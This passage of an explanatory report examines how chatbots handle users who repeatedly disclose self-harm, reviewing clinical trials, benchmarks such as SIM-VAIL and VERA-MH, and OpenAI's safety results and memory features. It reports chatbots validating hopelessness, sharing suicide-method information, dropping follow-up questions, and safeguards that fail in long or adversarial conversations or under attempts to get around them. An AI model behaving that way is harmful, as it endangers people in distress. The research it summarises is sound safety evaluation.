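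The best evidence for this fear comes from a British trial of a card offering telephone advice at any hour. The trial included 827 patients admitted to hospital after self-harm, according to a later report, *Crisis card following self-harm*. Quinlivan and colleagues report that among patients with several past episodes, 52 of the 194 who got the card (27%) harmed themselves again, compared with 33 of the 200 who didn't (17%; odds ratio 1.85, interval 1.14 to 3.03). These patients are the most like people who disclose persistently, and of everything tested in these trials, the card is the most like a chatbot that always answers.

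But this was one subgroup in one trial. The figures don't show whether the people who harmed themselves again had ever phoned, or whether the call went badly if they did. The calls went to on-call psychiatric trainees, who may have had little training in phone counselling. A disappointing response could explain the result just as well as a rewarding one.

Other clinicians fear that withholding contact feels like abandonment, especially to people who already expect others to leave. Research on why people harm themselves gives this concern some support. If most people do it to relieve painful emotions, refusing to talk to them doesn't remove that reward and may add to those emotions. The main DBT trials don't settle the matter, because they tested the 24-hour rule only as part of a large package that also offered a great deal of contact.

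The two views conflict less for a chatbot than for a therapist. A therapist's time is scarce, so an extra call is a reward, whereas a chatbot will talk about football at three in the morning for as long as the user likes. A user who mentions self-harm gets extra attention only if the chatbot becomes warmer or more interested in response. To avoid rewarding self-harm without abandoning Owen, the chatbot should take as much interest in his good days as in his bad ones, and it shouldn't turn cold or end the conversation when he says he has hurt himself.

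A chatbot shouldn't copy the 24-hour rule. Patients in DBT agree to the rule in advance, know their therapist and have another session booked. A chatbot's user may have nobody else that night, and the chatbot can't see how serious an injury is. It should first ask whether they need medical care and whether they are safe now. After that it can stay kind and practical, and leave the long conversation about what led to the injury for the next day. This approach is inferred from DBT, and nobody seems to have tested it in software.

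DBT coaching calls are also short because patients are supposed to use the skill themselves once they hang up. A chatbot that talks with Owen for three hours every bad night may help him get through it, but he gets no practice at managing without the chatbot and could come to depend on it. It would probably do better to help him choose one thing to try, let him try it on his own, and ask later how it went.

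## Has any chatbot or app been shown to reduce self-harm?

Owen might say that the chatbot is the only thing that gets him through the night, his score on a depression questionnaire might fall, or he might harm himself less often. Each of these can happen without the others, but research doesn't always distinguish between them. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review of chatbots and suicide risk, counts reduced suicidal thoughts, user engagement and accurate answers together as primary outcomes.

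None of the trials or reviews below shows that a chatbot or app reduces self-harm. In the largest trial, patients offered an online skills programme harmed themselves more often than patients who were never contacted. Apps do seem to reduce suicidal thoughts slightly, and at least one chatbot has reduced depression in a randomised trial.

### Two online programmes for nearly 19,000 patients

Gregory Simon and colleagues ran this trial in four American health systems and reported it in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022). Patients there routinely fill in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. Its last question asks how often they have had thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks. Adults who answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day" were eligible if they used the online patient portal.

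The researchers randomly assigned 18,882 of these patients without asking them first. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, the trial's protocol, calls this a modified Zelen design. A third of the patients continued with usual care and weren't told about the study. The others got a message that expressed concern and offered one of two programmes, which they could decline. Anyone who didn't respond got a reminder after three days and up to two more rounds of invitations. The analysis included people who never took part in a programme, so it measured the effect of offering one to everyone at risk, including those who would never volunteer for a trial.

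In the care management programme, a care manager sent regular messages with structured questions about suicide risk, then recommended follow-up care and told the patient's own clinicians. The skills programme used videos to teach four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy: mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, paced breathing and "opposite action", which means acting against the urge that comes with an emotion. A coach sent encouragement and reminders. Both programmes lasted up to a year and supplemented usual care.

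| Group | Patients analysed | Ever took part | Took part beyond 3 months | Self-harm within 18 months | Hazard ratio (97.5% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | – | – | 162 (3.10%) | – |
| Care management | 6,230 | 30.9% | 25.9% | 172 (3.27%) | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 38.8% | 12.3% | 206 (3.92%) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

The paper's abstract also gives 3.27% for usual care, apparently by mistake. The 3.10% in Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) fits the counts better.

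A hazard ratio compares how quickly people in two groups have a first event. A ratio of 1.29 means that, among patients who had not yet harmed themselves, those offered skills training were about 29% more likely to do so in any given week than those under usual care. About one extra person harmed themselves for every 122 offered the programme. The interval only just excludes 1, so the increase could be due to chance, but a substantial benefit looks very unlikely. The care management result is less clear because its interval includes both a modest benefit and a modest harm.

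### Why might a skills course make things worse?

The programme may have changed what hospitals recorded. Someone in touch with a coach may be more willing to seek care after self-harm, or to admit that an injury was deliberate. The researchers had planned two checks for this. When they counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, which is harder to leave untreated, the hazard ratio was 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91). When they added suspicious injuries and poisonings that nobody had recorded as self-harm, it was 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41). The first result counts against this explanation, though the estimate is imprecise. The lower ratio in the second check could reflect a change in recording, but adding genuine accidents would also shrink the difference.

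The paper's explanation, quoted in The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*, is that some patients found these limited programmes disappointing and became more discouraged. According to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), risk was highest among patients in both programmes who started and then stopped within three months, and lowest among those who declined at the outset.

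That pattern alone doesn't show that disappointment caused self-harm, because people whose lives are getting worse may be more likely to sign up and then drop out. But randomisation should have put about as many such people in each group, so they are unlikely to explain why the skills group did worse than usual care. The skills programme also lost far more of its participants early. *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed, 2021) reports that about 1,650 people tried it and didn't continue past three months, compared with about 315 in care management. If trying something and giving up is discouraging, this could explain why only the skills programme seemed to do harm. That is plausible, but the trial wasn't designed to test it.

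Barbara Stanley, who co-designed the safety plan, and Lisa Dixon wrote an editorial on the trial. They suggested that the problem may have been how the programmes were delivered rather than the therapies behind them. In a passage quoted by the psychiatrist David Gratzer, they also argued that the trial was probably too small, because most people with suicidal thoughts never harm themselves. That would help explain how the trial could have missed a real benefit. It explains an apparent harm less well, although small trials tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

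The trial's interim safety checks also made both programmes look more dangerous than they were. An ethics board had ruled that the checks could not use data on people who declined a programme, and these people had the lowest risk. The last check, in 2019, raised an alarm, but the result fell below the alarm threshold once the researchers included everyone.

Nothing in the skills programme looks dangerous, and chatbots offer similar help. ChatGPT, for example, offers grounding exercises. Without the usual-care group, the researchers would have seen only that about 96% of patients had no recorded self-harm, and they might well have called the programme a success. A company that offers breathing exercises to distressed users without a comparison group could make the same mistake.

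The result doesn't transfer directly to chatbots, though, because these patients hadn't asked for the programme, while a chatbot's user has started the conversation. The user can also tell the chatbot immediately if a suggestion doesn't help. Simon told the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory that a study team should stop contacting patients who find the contact unhelpful, and that real-time feedback is essential. If Owen says that paced breathing makes him feel worse, the chatbot should stop suggesting it and ask what happened when he tried it.

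### Apps for suicidal thoughts

Many apps and websites for suicidal thoughts are self-guided, so people work through the exercises alone. *Effectiveness of online and mobile telephone applications (‘apps’)*, a review that searched for studies up to March 2017, found 14 studies with 3,356 participants. Suicidal thoughts eased among people using the tools, but the review found no evidence that the tools affected self-harm or suicide attempts. Most of the studies had at least one serious weakness, and some had no control group.

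*Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care* (Britton, Berrouiguet and colleagues, 2022) describes two reviews from 2020 that reached different conclusions. Stefanopoulou and colleagues thought there was too little information to say whether self-guided tools reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Torok and colleagues found that they reduce suicidal thoughts. The reduction was statistically significant for tools that address suicide directly, but not for tools aimed at other psychiatric symptoms. This is weak evidence that tools that address suicide directly work better, because one result can be significant and another not even when the true effects are similar. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a general wellbeing app helps with suicidal thoughts.

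A newer review, *Digital Interventions for Symptoms of Borderline Personality Disorder*, pooled 18 studies of digital tools and suicidal ideation. Ideation was 0.13 standard deviations lower with the tools (interval 0.01 to 0.25), so the average user would score lower than about 55% of the comparison group. A third of the participants gave no data after treatment, and an effect this small could disappear if they had done slightly worse than the rest. Only two of the 20 studies the review found were at low risk of bias.

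There is even less evidence on people who have already attempted suicide. Only one of the 36 trials in Homan and colleagues' review of brief interventions used digital technology. In that trial, Keyworth and colleagues (2025) gave people an online "volitional help sheet", on which they match situations that tempt them to self-harm with something else they could do. The control group filled in a similar sheet about physical activity, which is a good comparison because both groups spent time on a task. The review lists the self-harm sheet as not effective. The trial was also the only one of the 36 to measure non-suicidal self-injury.

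### Therabot and other chatbot trials

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and trained it on simulated cognitive behavioural therapy conversations written by experts. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the Therabot trial as the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot that generates its own replies.

The researchers recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder through online advertisements. They gave 106 of them access to Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts for the first four. The other 104 went on a waiting list. On average, Therabot's users spent about six hours with it and sent 260 messages. They rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist.

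Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that depression scores on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27, fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waiting list. That 3.5-point difference is a better measure of Therabot's effect than Dartmouth's headline figure of a 51% fall in symptoms among people with depression, which includes improvement that would have happened anyway. A 3.5-point difference is worthwhile, though a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat.

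The depression result is also weak evidence about suicidal thoughts. The PHQ-9's question about them contributes at most three of the 27 points, so someone who sleeps better and has more energy could improve by 3.5 points while thinking about death as often as before. It is unclear from Dartmouth's account whether the trial excluded people at high risk of suicide. Some other chatbot studies have excluded people with a suicidal plan or intent, or a recent attempt, so their results may not apply to those people.

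The Therabot trial also tested a chatbot supervised by a clinical team. When Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct a bad reply, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. At the same rate, a service with a million similar users would need staff to step in over safety about 140,000 times in a couple of months. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the study, said that no generative AI was ready to work on its own in mental health.

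Not every trial has found a benefit. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* tested Wysa, a mental health chatbot, with people in London who were waiting for talking therapy. Depression scores improved by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Only 76 people took part and 30 of them dropped out, so the trial could have missed a real difference.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) used a more informative comparison. It assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone, which can help separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of having something to talk to. But it measured depression, anxiety and wellbeing, not self-harm.

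*Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (Shankar, Lim and Xu, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and highlighted three randomised trials with clear benefits, including Therabot's. Poor crisis detection came up as a problem in 21 of the 27 studies. Another review, *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026), recommends follow-up studies of how a chatbot's responses affect people in the short and long term. Further Therabot trials may provide some answers, as Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) mentions several that are finishing or about to start.

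### When users say a chatbot saved them

Some users say that a chatbot kept them alive. In a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, about 3% said that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. There is no reason to doubt their sincerity, and some may well be right.

But a person can't observe what would have happened without the chatbot. As with callers to a crisis line, the worst might have passed anyway. The survey also missed anyone who had died, and it was less likely to reach people who quit Replika because it made them feel worse. Even if all of those 3% are right, the figure can't show whether the chatbot prevented more harm than it caused.

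Surveys are better at showing why people choose a chatbot and what they find helpful or hurtful. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) combines Reddit posts with a survey of people recruited online to study how people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems use chatbots for support. If users turn to a chatbot because they feel like a burden, a trial could test whether it helps for the chatbot to discuss that feeling before suggesting they call someone.

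A large chatbot company could easily find 19,000 users for a trial of that kind. Measuring the outcome would be harder, because Simon's team could look up hospital and death records, while a company sees only what users choose to type. If one version of a chatbot made people stop mentioning self-harm, that version would look safer in the chat logs. The company would need users' consent to link their accounts to health records, or at least to contact them months later, including those who had stopped using the chatbot.

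## Do safeguards hold as a conversation grows longer?

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later it gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

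Later research largely supports this. Models get worse at recognising suicidal thoughts late in a conversation, although the strongest models still recognise them better than most clinicians do. There is less evidence on whether their replies also get worse, and none of the tests below follows a user from one conversation to the next.

### Why length might matter

OpenAI described the problem but not its cause. There are at least three plausible explanations, and more than one may be true.

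One reason safeguards may weaken in a long conversation is that the model's instructions become a smaller share of the text it processes. A page of instructions might be most of that text when the user sends a first message, but less than 1% of it after weeks in the same chat. The model draws on all of the text to produce each word, so an instruction to ask directly about suicide may have less influence than it did at the start.

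The model may also adapt to the user. Language models learn to continue a text in a way that fits what came before, so a chatbot picks up a user's vocabulary and humour. After a hundred resigned messages, a resigned reply fits better than a hopeful one. The chatbot's own replies are also part of the text, so one bad answer makes another more likely. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models' answers to a moral dilemma and their use of software tools changed substantially after ten rounds of discussion. Real conversations often last tens or hundreds of rounds.

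The third possibility is that safety training doesn't cover long conversations well. Companies train models partly on example conversations, and short examples take less work to write and check. If few of the examples are hundreds of messages long, good behaviour in short chats may not carry over to long ones.

These explanations suggest different remedies. If the instructions get lost, repeating them should help. If the model has adapted to the conversation, repeating them should help less, and the conversation's content should matter as well as its length.

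### The same task at different depths

*Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test so far. The researchers preregistered their plan, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. They took 400 clinician-checked statements, some expressing suicidal ideation and some not, and inserted them into five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones, at points from the beginning to 200 speaker turns in. Then 49 models and eight clinicians judged whether each statement expressed suicidal ideation.

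The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of suicidal statements the model flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect F1 score is 1, and a model can't get close to it by flagging everything, because its precision would be poor. But two models with the same score may not be equally safe, because one can miss more suicidal statements than the other. If half of the 400 statements express suicidal ideation, a model that catches 172 of those 200 and raises 28 false alarms has an F1 of 0.86. A model that catches only 156 and raises six false alarms also has an F1 of 0.86, although it misses 16 more suicidal statements.

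F1 fell as transcripts grew longer in every family of models. Larger and newer models did better, but they also declined. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start of a transcript and 200 turns in, but eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns. The decline is a reason to distrust safety scores based only on short conversations, but not a reason to think that a therapist reading the same transcript would catch more.

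Kalinich and colleagues then tested 12 of the best models in conversations of up to 1,500 turns. If each message and each reply counts as a turn, that is about five months of conversation for the average Therabot user, who sent 260 messages in eight weeks. Scores depended on the content of the conversation as well as its length, and fell furthest when the preceding text was adversarial, meaning it was designed to undermine the model's safeguards.

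Repeating the instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in the therapy transcripts and recovered 89% of the loss. With adversarial text, it raised F1 by 0.08 and recovered only 38%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that F1 had fallen by about 0.13 in the therapy transcripts and 0.21 after adversarial text.

In an ordinary supportive conversation, most of the problem may be that the instructions get lost, which software can easily remedy by repeating them every so often. A reminder helps much less when the earlier text has pushed the model in a bad direction. Someone who discloses self-harm for months could be in either situation. Owen, who mostly talks about his shifts and his daughter, seems closer to the first. Sophie Rottenberg, who repeated a request until ChatGPT complied, seems closer to the second. She wasn't attacking the system, but repeated pressure may affect a model much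 as an attack would, whatever the reason for it.

The test was easier than real life in one respect, because the models were asked to look for suicidal statements. A chatbot discussing football has to notice one without being asked. The statements also appeared in other people's conversations, so nothing had led up to them, whereas Owen has written his sentence on about sixty nights. That history might make his next disclosure easier to recognise or make the sentence look normal, and this experiment can't show which.

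### Fewer invitations to keep talking

OpenAI was worried that a model would become too permissive in a long conversation, but a model can also withdraw from the user. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. They had 43 American therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversations with an open model called OLMo-2-32b. Each client made seven statements, each adding one risk factor, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or past self-injury. The participants put the statements into their own words and marked whether each of 829 replies named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to seek support, gave a specific resource and invited them to say more.

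Only 14% of the replies invited the person to continue, and invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the latest statement was about past non-suicidal self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. Over the same seven turns, the odds that the model would name the risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns. Nearly every reply was empathetic and encouraged the person to seek support, but only 41% gave a specific resource.

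A user would therefore get kind replies that named the danger more and more clearly but rarely invited them to say more. Judd and colleagues argue that this could feel like stigma or abandonment and discourage people from seeking help. That is plausible, but they had therapists rate the replies and didn't measure the effect on anyone in distress. Each turn also added a new risk factor, so the study can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of a more worrying one. It covered one model and only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors. Other developers should check their models for the same pattern, but it is too early to assume they will find it.

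### SIM-VAIL and the loop between user and chatbot

Recruiting therapists for every test is slow, so some researchers have a language model play the user instead. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this with a test called SIM-VAIL. They combined five vulnerabilities, including depression, mania and psychosis, with six aims, such as getting approval for something risky or having one's suffering romanticised. Each of the 30 simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour, along with other measures of risk and quality.

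The loop in the paper's title is easiest to see with depression. A user says everything is hopeless, and the chatbot replies that it's understandable to withdraw from people. The user feels understood, withdraws further and comes back more hopeless, and the chatbot validates that too. Each reply might look supportive by itself, so a test of single messages could pass all of them.

The chatbots' concerning behaviour tended to increase as conversations went on. It rose most steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis and more gradually with depressed ones. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, and others got worse and then recovered. When depressed users romanticised their suffering, the chatbots were more likely to say things that could enable self-harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for concerning behaviour, but it also played most of the simulated users, which might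 have affected its result. Grok 4 had the highest score. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except in the Grok family.

The rise is weaker evidence of degradation than it seems, because the simulated user was meant to probe for weaknesses. If its messages got harder to handle with each turn, the replies could get worse even if the safeguards had not weakened. Kalinich and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using the same set of statements throughout.

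The test later appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026). According to the University of Oxford, the study found that replacing a single concerning reply early in a conversation made later exchanges safer. This is probably its most useful result, because the researchers changed the conversations instead of only observing them. The result fits the idea that a model's bad answers make more bad answers likely, though the better reply may also have changed what the simulated user said next. For persistent disclosure, it suggests that a company should look for the first reply that goes wrong instead of waiting for an obviously dangerous one.

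The university also warns that SIM-VAIL puts chatbots under deliberate stress, so its results don't show how often concerning conversations happen in ordinary use.

### VERA-MH and repeated questions

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test developed by Spring Health, an American mental health company, that deals only with suicide risk. It uses 100 simulated users, 90 with some level of risk and ten with none. Each has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot being tested. A model then judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. They cover whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and was clear about the limits of AI.

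VERA-MH has been tried on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. By design, it gives no overall score, so it is better at finding a model's weak points than at ranking models.

In one way, VERA-MH suits long conversations better than DistressBench, because it judges the whole conversation rather than only the last reply. It also marks a chatbot down for repeating safety questions when nothing suggests that the risk has increased. Belli and colleagues point out that a response can be safe once but harmful when repeated many times, and Owen would probably say the same of the emergency message he keeps seeing.

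But the test treats every conversation as new, so it doesn't score what a chatbot knows about Owen from earlier weeks. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry such information between conversations, need a different kind of test. The test also rates each conversation only as a whole, so it can't show whether the replies got worse along the way.

### What the 81% failure rate measured

Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* reports that the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek had an 81% failure rate on sensitive mental health questions. This is not a failure rate for suicide and self-harm, and it does not measure what happens as conversations get longer.

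In *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!*, Schoene, Canca and colleagues (2026) tried to get around chatbots' safeguards on 16 mental health conditions. According to the abstract, the safeguards held reliably only for suicide and self-harm. For eating disorders, substance use disorder and major depression, failure rates reached 100% in some cases. The number of models tested is six in the abstract and eight in the university's article.

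This is fairly good news about explicit requests related to self-harm. It is less reassuring about persistent disclosure, because someone who talks to a chatbot for months will probably talk about much more than self-harm. Depression and drug use are common among people who harm themselves, and a safeguard that works only when the conversation is plainly about suicide won't cover those subjects.

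The company Mpathic tested six leading models and found that they mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide, but struggled when risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Common Sense Media, which advises parents on technology, had reported something similar about teenagers. It found that models often gave suitable scripted replies in brief exchanges, but that their performance "degraded dramatically" in longer ones, according to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*.

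### OpenAI's own results

In October 2025, two months after acknowledging the problem, OpenAI published test results for an updated GPT-5. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's responses met the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared it with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesirable answers. OpenAI also created a separate set of long conversations, based on realistic scenarios it considered likely to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable.

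That last figure is encouraging, but it may measure only a narrow skill. OpenAI's accompanying chart covers long conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. A model could refuse every such request and still become cold, repetitive or hopeless in a conversation where nobody asks for instructions. The post also doesn't say how long the conversations were, so we can't compare them with the 1,500 turns in Kalinich's study.

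The 91% also depends on whose standards the company applies. When clinicians judged whether responses about mental health were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A reasonable clinician might therefore accept some of the remaining 9% of replies and reject some of the 91%.

OpenAI reasonably says its error rates on its hardest tests don't represent ordinary use. But even a very low error rate adds up for someone who keeps coming back. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in one conversation out of every thousand. Someone who discloses once has a 0.1% chance of receiving one, while someone who discloses every night for a year has about a 31% chance of receiving at least one, if each night is independent. In practice the nights aren't independent, and the risk may be concentrated among a few users whose conversations have already gone wrong. Companies should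 therefore report how many users who disclose repeatedly ever receive a harmful reply, as well as the share of conversations that contain one.

### Who plays the user, and who marks the answers?

SIM-VAIL and VERA-MH both depend on models that imitate people in distress. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues asked clinicians to check an earlier version of VERA-MH using 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. The clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication 2.9 out of 5 on average. The researchers had told each simulated user how openly to disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched that instruction only 36.5% of the time.

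Simulated users have improved since the earliest versions, which wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Newer ones can leave if they don't expect to get anything more from the conversation, and many do, in apparent frustration. A real person might leave and return the next night less willing to mention suicide, which a test that starts afresh each time can't capture.

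The AI judges that grade the answers have done better. Bentley and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Clinicians scored 0.77 with each other, and the main AI judge scored 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus. But of the 106 ratings where that consensus was "high potential for harm", individual judges identified only 77% to 85%. A company that relied on one judge could miss about one in five of the most serious failures.

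Clinicians do not always provide a clear standard either. When two of them disagreed about the chatbot's behaviour, the most common split was between calling it best practice and seeing high potential for harm. AI judges that match the clinicians' consensus will also repeat any mistakes in it.

### Noticing risk is only the first step

Chatbots can notice suicide risk and still respond poorly, as clinicians' ratings in the VERA-MH study show. The chatbot failed to notice possible risk in only 1.5% of ratings, but in 53.3% it failed to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe at that moment. It also didn't give a specific 24-hour crisis service in 15.2% of ratings, and it shared information about possible suicide methods in 3.7%. The ratings covered GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, so newer models may do better.

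*Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) found the same gap in AI intake interviews with simulated psychiatric patients. The model detected safety concerns more often than clinicians did, but explored what it found less than half as often. In most runs, the model changed the subject after the patient disclosed a passive wish to be dead.

*Risk and Refusal* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI replies tended to score higher on empathy than replies from human peers, but offered less depth and asked fewer clarifying questions. A chatbot can easily show empathy in a single reply, but asking a follow-up question commits it to dealing with the answer. Asking is also the only way to find out whether tonight is different for Owen.

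Kalinich's remedy, repeating the instructions, helped models label suicidal statements correctly, but nobody has shown that it helps them ask better follow-up questions. A company could test this by giving a model the same disclosure at turn 5 and turn 500, with and without the repeated instructions, and having clinicians compare the replies without knowing which is which.

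## What should the system remember, and should it follow up?

Without memory, a chatbot starts each new conversation from nothing, even if its safeguards held through a long previous one. For someone who discloses self-harm over months, a short record that they can read and correct would probably make the replies more useful. There is much less evidence on follow-up, because nobody seems to have tested whether an unprompted message from a chatbot can work as a caring contact.

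### What continuity takes

Continuity of care is support in which each contact builds on the ones before it. To provide it, a chatbot needs to remember at least what the person has disclosed, what they say helps, whether they have a safety plan, and what they agreed to try last time.

Suppose Dana, who made her plan on a Sunday night, opens a new chat a week later and writes that the thoughts are back. A chatbot with no memory of the earlier chat may suggest ringing a friend, which she has already said she can't do at that hour. One that remembers it can ask whether the radio helped and whether she went to her brother's for dinner. If she didn't go, it can ask what got in the way and help her change the plan.

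The record also needs dates. An entry like "Suicidal thoughts on two Sundays in March, no intent, eased by the radio" lets the chatbot compare tonight's disclosure with Dana's own baseline, while "suicidal" by itself is of little use.

In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built a memory system based on what outsiders have worked out about commercial chatbots. It stored facts about the user and dated summaries of recent chats. Before each reply, the software added a selection of these notes to the context window, ranking them partly by how recent they were. The selection could take up about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A system like this could leave out a safety plan from the spring in favor of newer notes about football unless its designers protect the plan.

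### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a note, how much of the past to include and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time but doesn't say how long.

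The notes are mainly for requests that look harmless by themselves. Someone might write on Monday about wanting to die, then ask a seemingly ordinary question in a new chat on Thursday. The note lets ChatGPT connect the two and decline to give dangerous details.

In OpenAI's tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate for either figure, so the 39% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%.

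The figures do limit how high the earlier rates could have been. Across conversations, at most 72% of responses were safe before the update, because a 39% rise from anything higher would have passed 100%. By the same reasoning, the limit for long conversations was 67%. (If OpenAI meant percentage points, both limits are lower.) ChatGPT must therefore have failed at least a third of the long test conversations, although in October 2025 OpenAI had reported that its models scored above 95% on long conversations. The two tests probably measure different things. The earlier one covered users who asked outright for instructions, while the new one covers requests whose meaning depends on something the user said earlier.

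The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations. That average could reflect many small errors or a few serious ones. If every summary had scored either 5 or 1, about one in six would have scored 1.

Safety summaries don't provide continuity of care, and OpenAI doesn't present them as general long-term memory. ChatGPT may learn from them that Dana was suicidal last week, but there is no reason to expect them to include the radio or her brother.

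It is hard to find anything comparable at other companies. Saltz and Leibowicz's February 2026 comparison of self-harm policies lists no memory feature. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, write that Claude relies mainly on material that users supply or edit, while Gemini can draw on a user's email and calendar. Anthropic has also offered memory drawn from past chats since 2025. These are general-purpose memories, which may or may not include a user's safety plan.

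### What a memory can get wrong

A mistake in memory can do more damage than a mistake in one reply because it can affect every later conversation. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about its users. They judged 84% to be directly grounded in what the user had shared, so about one in six was not. Accurate memories also go out of date. If Owen once said he stays alive for his daughter and she has since stopped speaking to him, reminding him of it could hurt him badly.

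*MemEvoBench* (2026), a safety test for AI memory, checks for a fault called "historical label fixation", in which an early impression becomes a fixed diagnosis. In its example, a user with a record of anxiety reports sleeping little without feeling tired, talking very fast and then crashing. The assistant recommends more of the same coping strategies, whereas a clinician would want to check for mania.

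A label can also affect conversations where it isn't relevant. If Owen wants a sad song for a colleague's leaving party, he doesn't need a crisis number. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models let irrelevant memories affect their replies, and found a median failure rate of 53%. More reassuringly, users in OpenAI's tests had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with safety summaries and replies written without them.

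The median failure rate in *PersistBench* was even higher, at 97%, when the stored memories could reinforce a user's biases. Its samples were chosen to expose this fault, so the rate doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use. But if the memory includes Owen's belief that he is a burden, the chatbot may start to treat it as a fact. Earlier text in a chat can also make a model worse at recognising suicidal thoughts. A system that forgets has an advantage here, because opening a new chat clears that text away. A memory full of hopeless themes would bring some of it back.

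A safer record would focus on what Owen has tried and what helped, and would note his darkest beliefs only as things he said on a certain date. It should also change over time. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes ChatGPT's newer general memory, gives the example of a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore that is later revised to say the trip has happened. Unlike a trip, suicidal thoughts have no end date, so the chatbot would have to ask Owen whether the note is still true.

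### What users should see and delete

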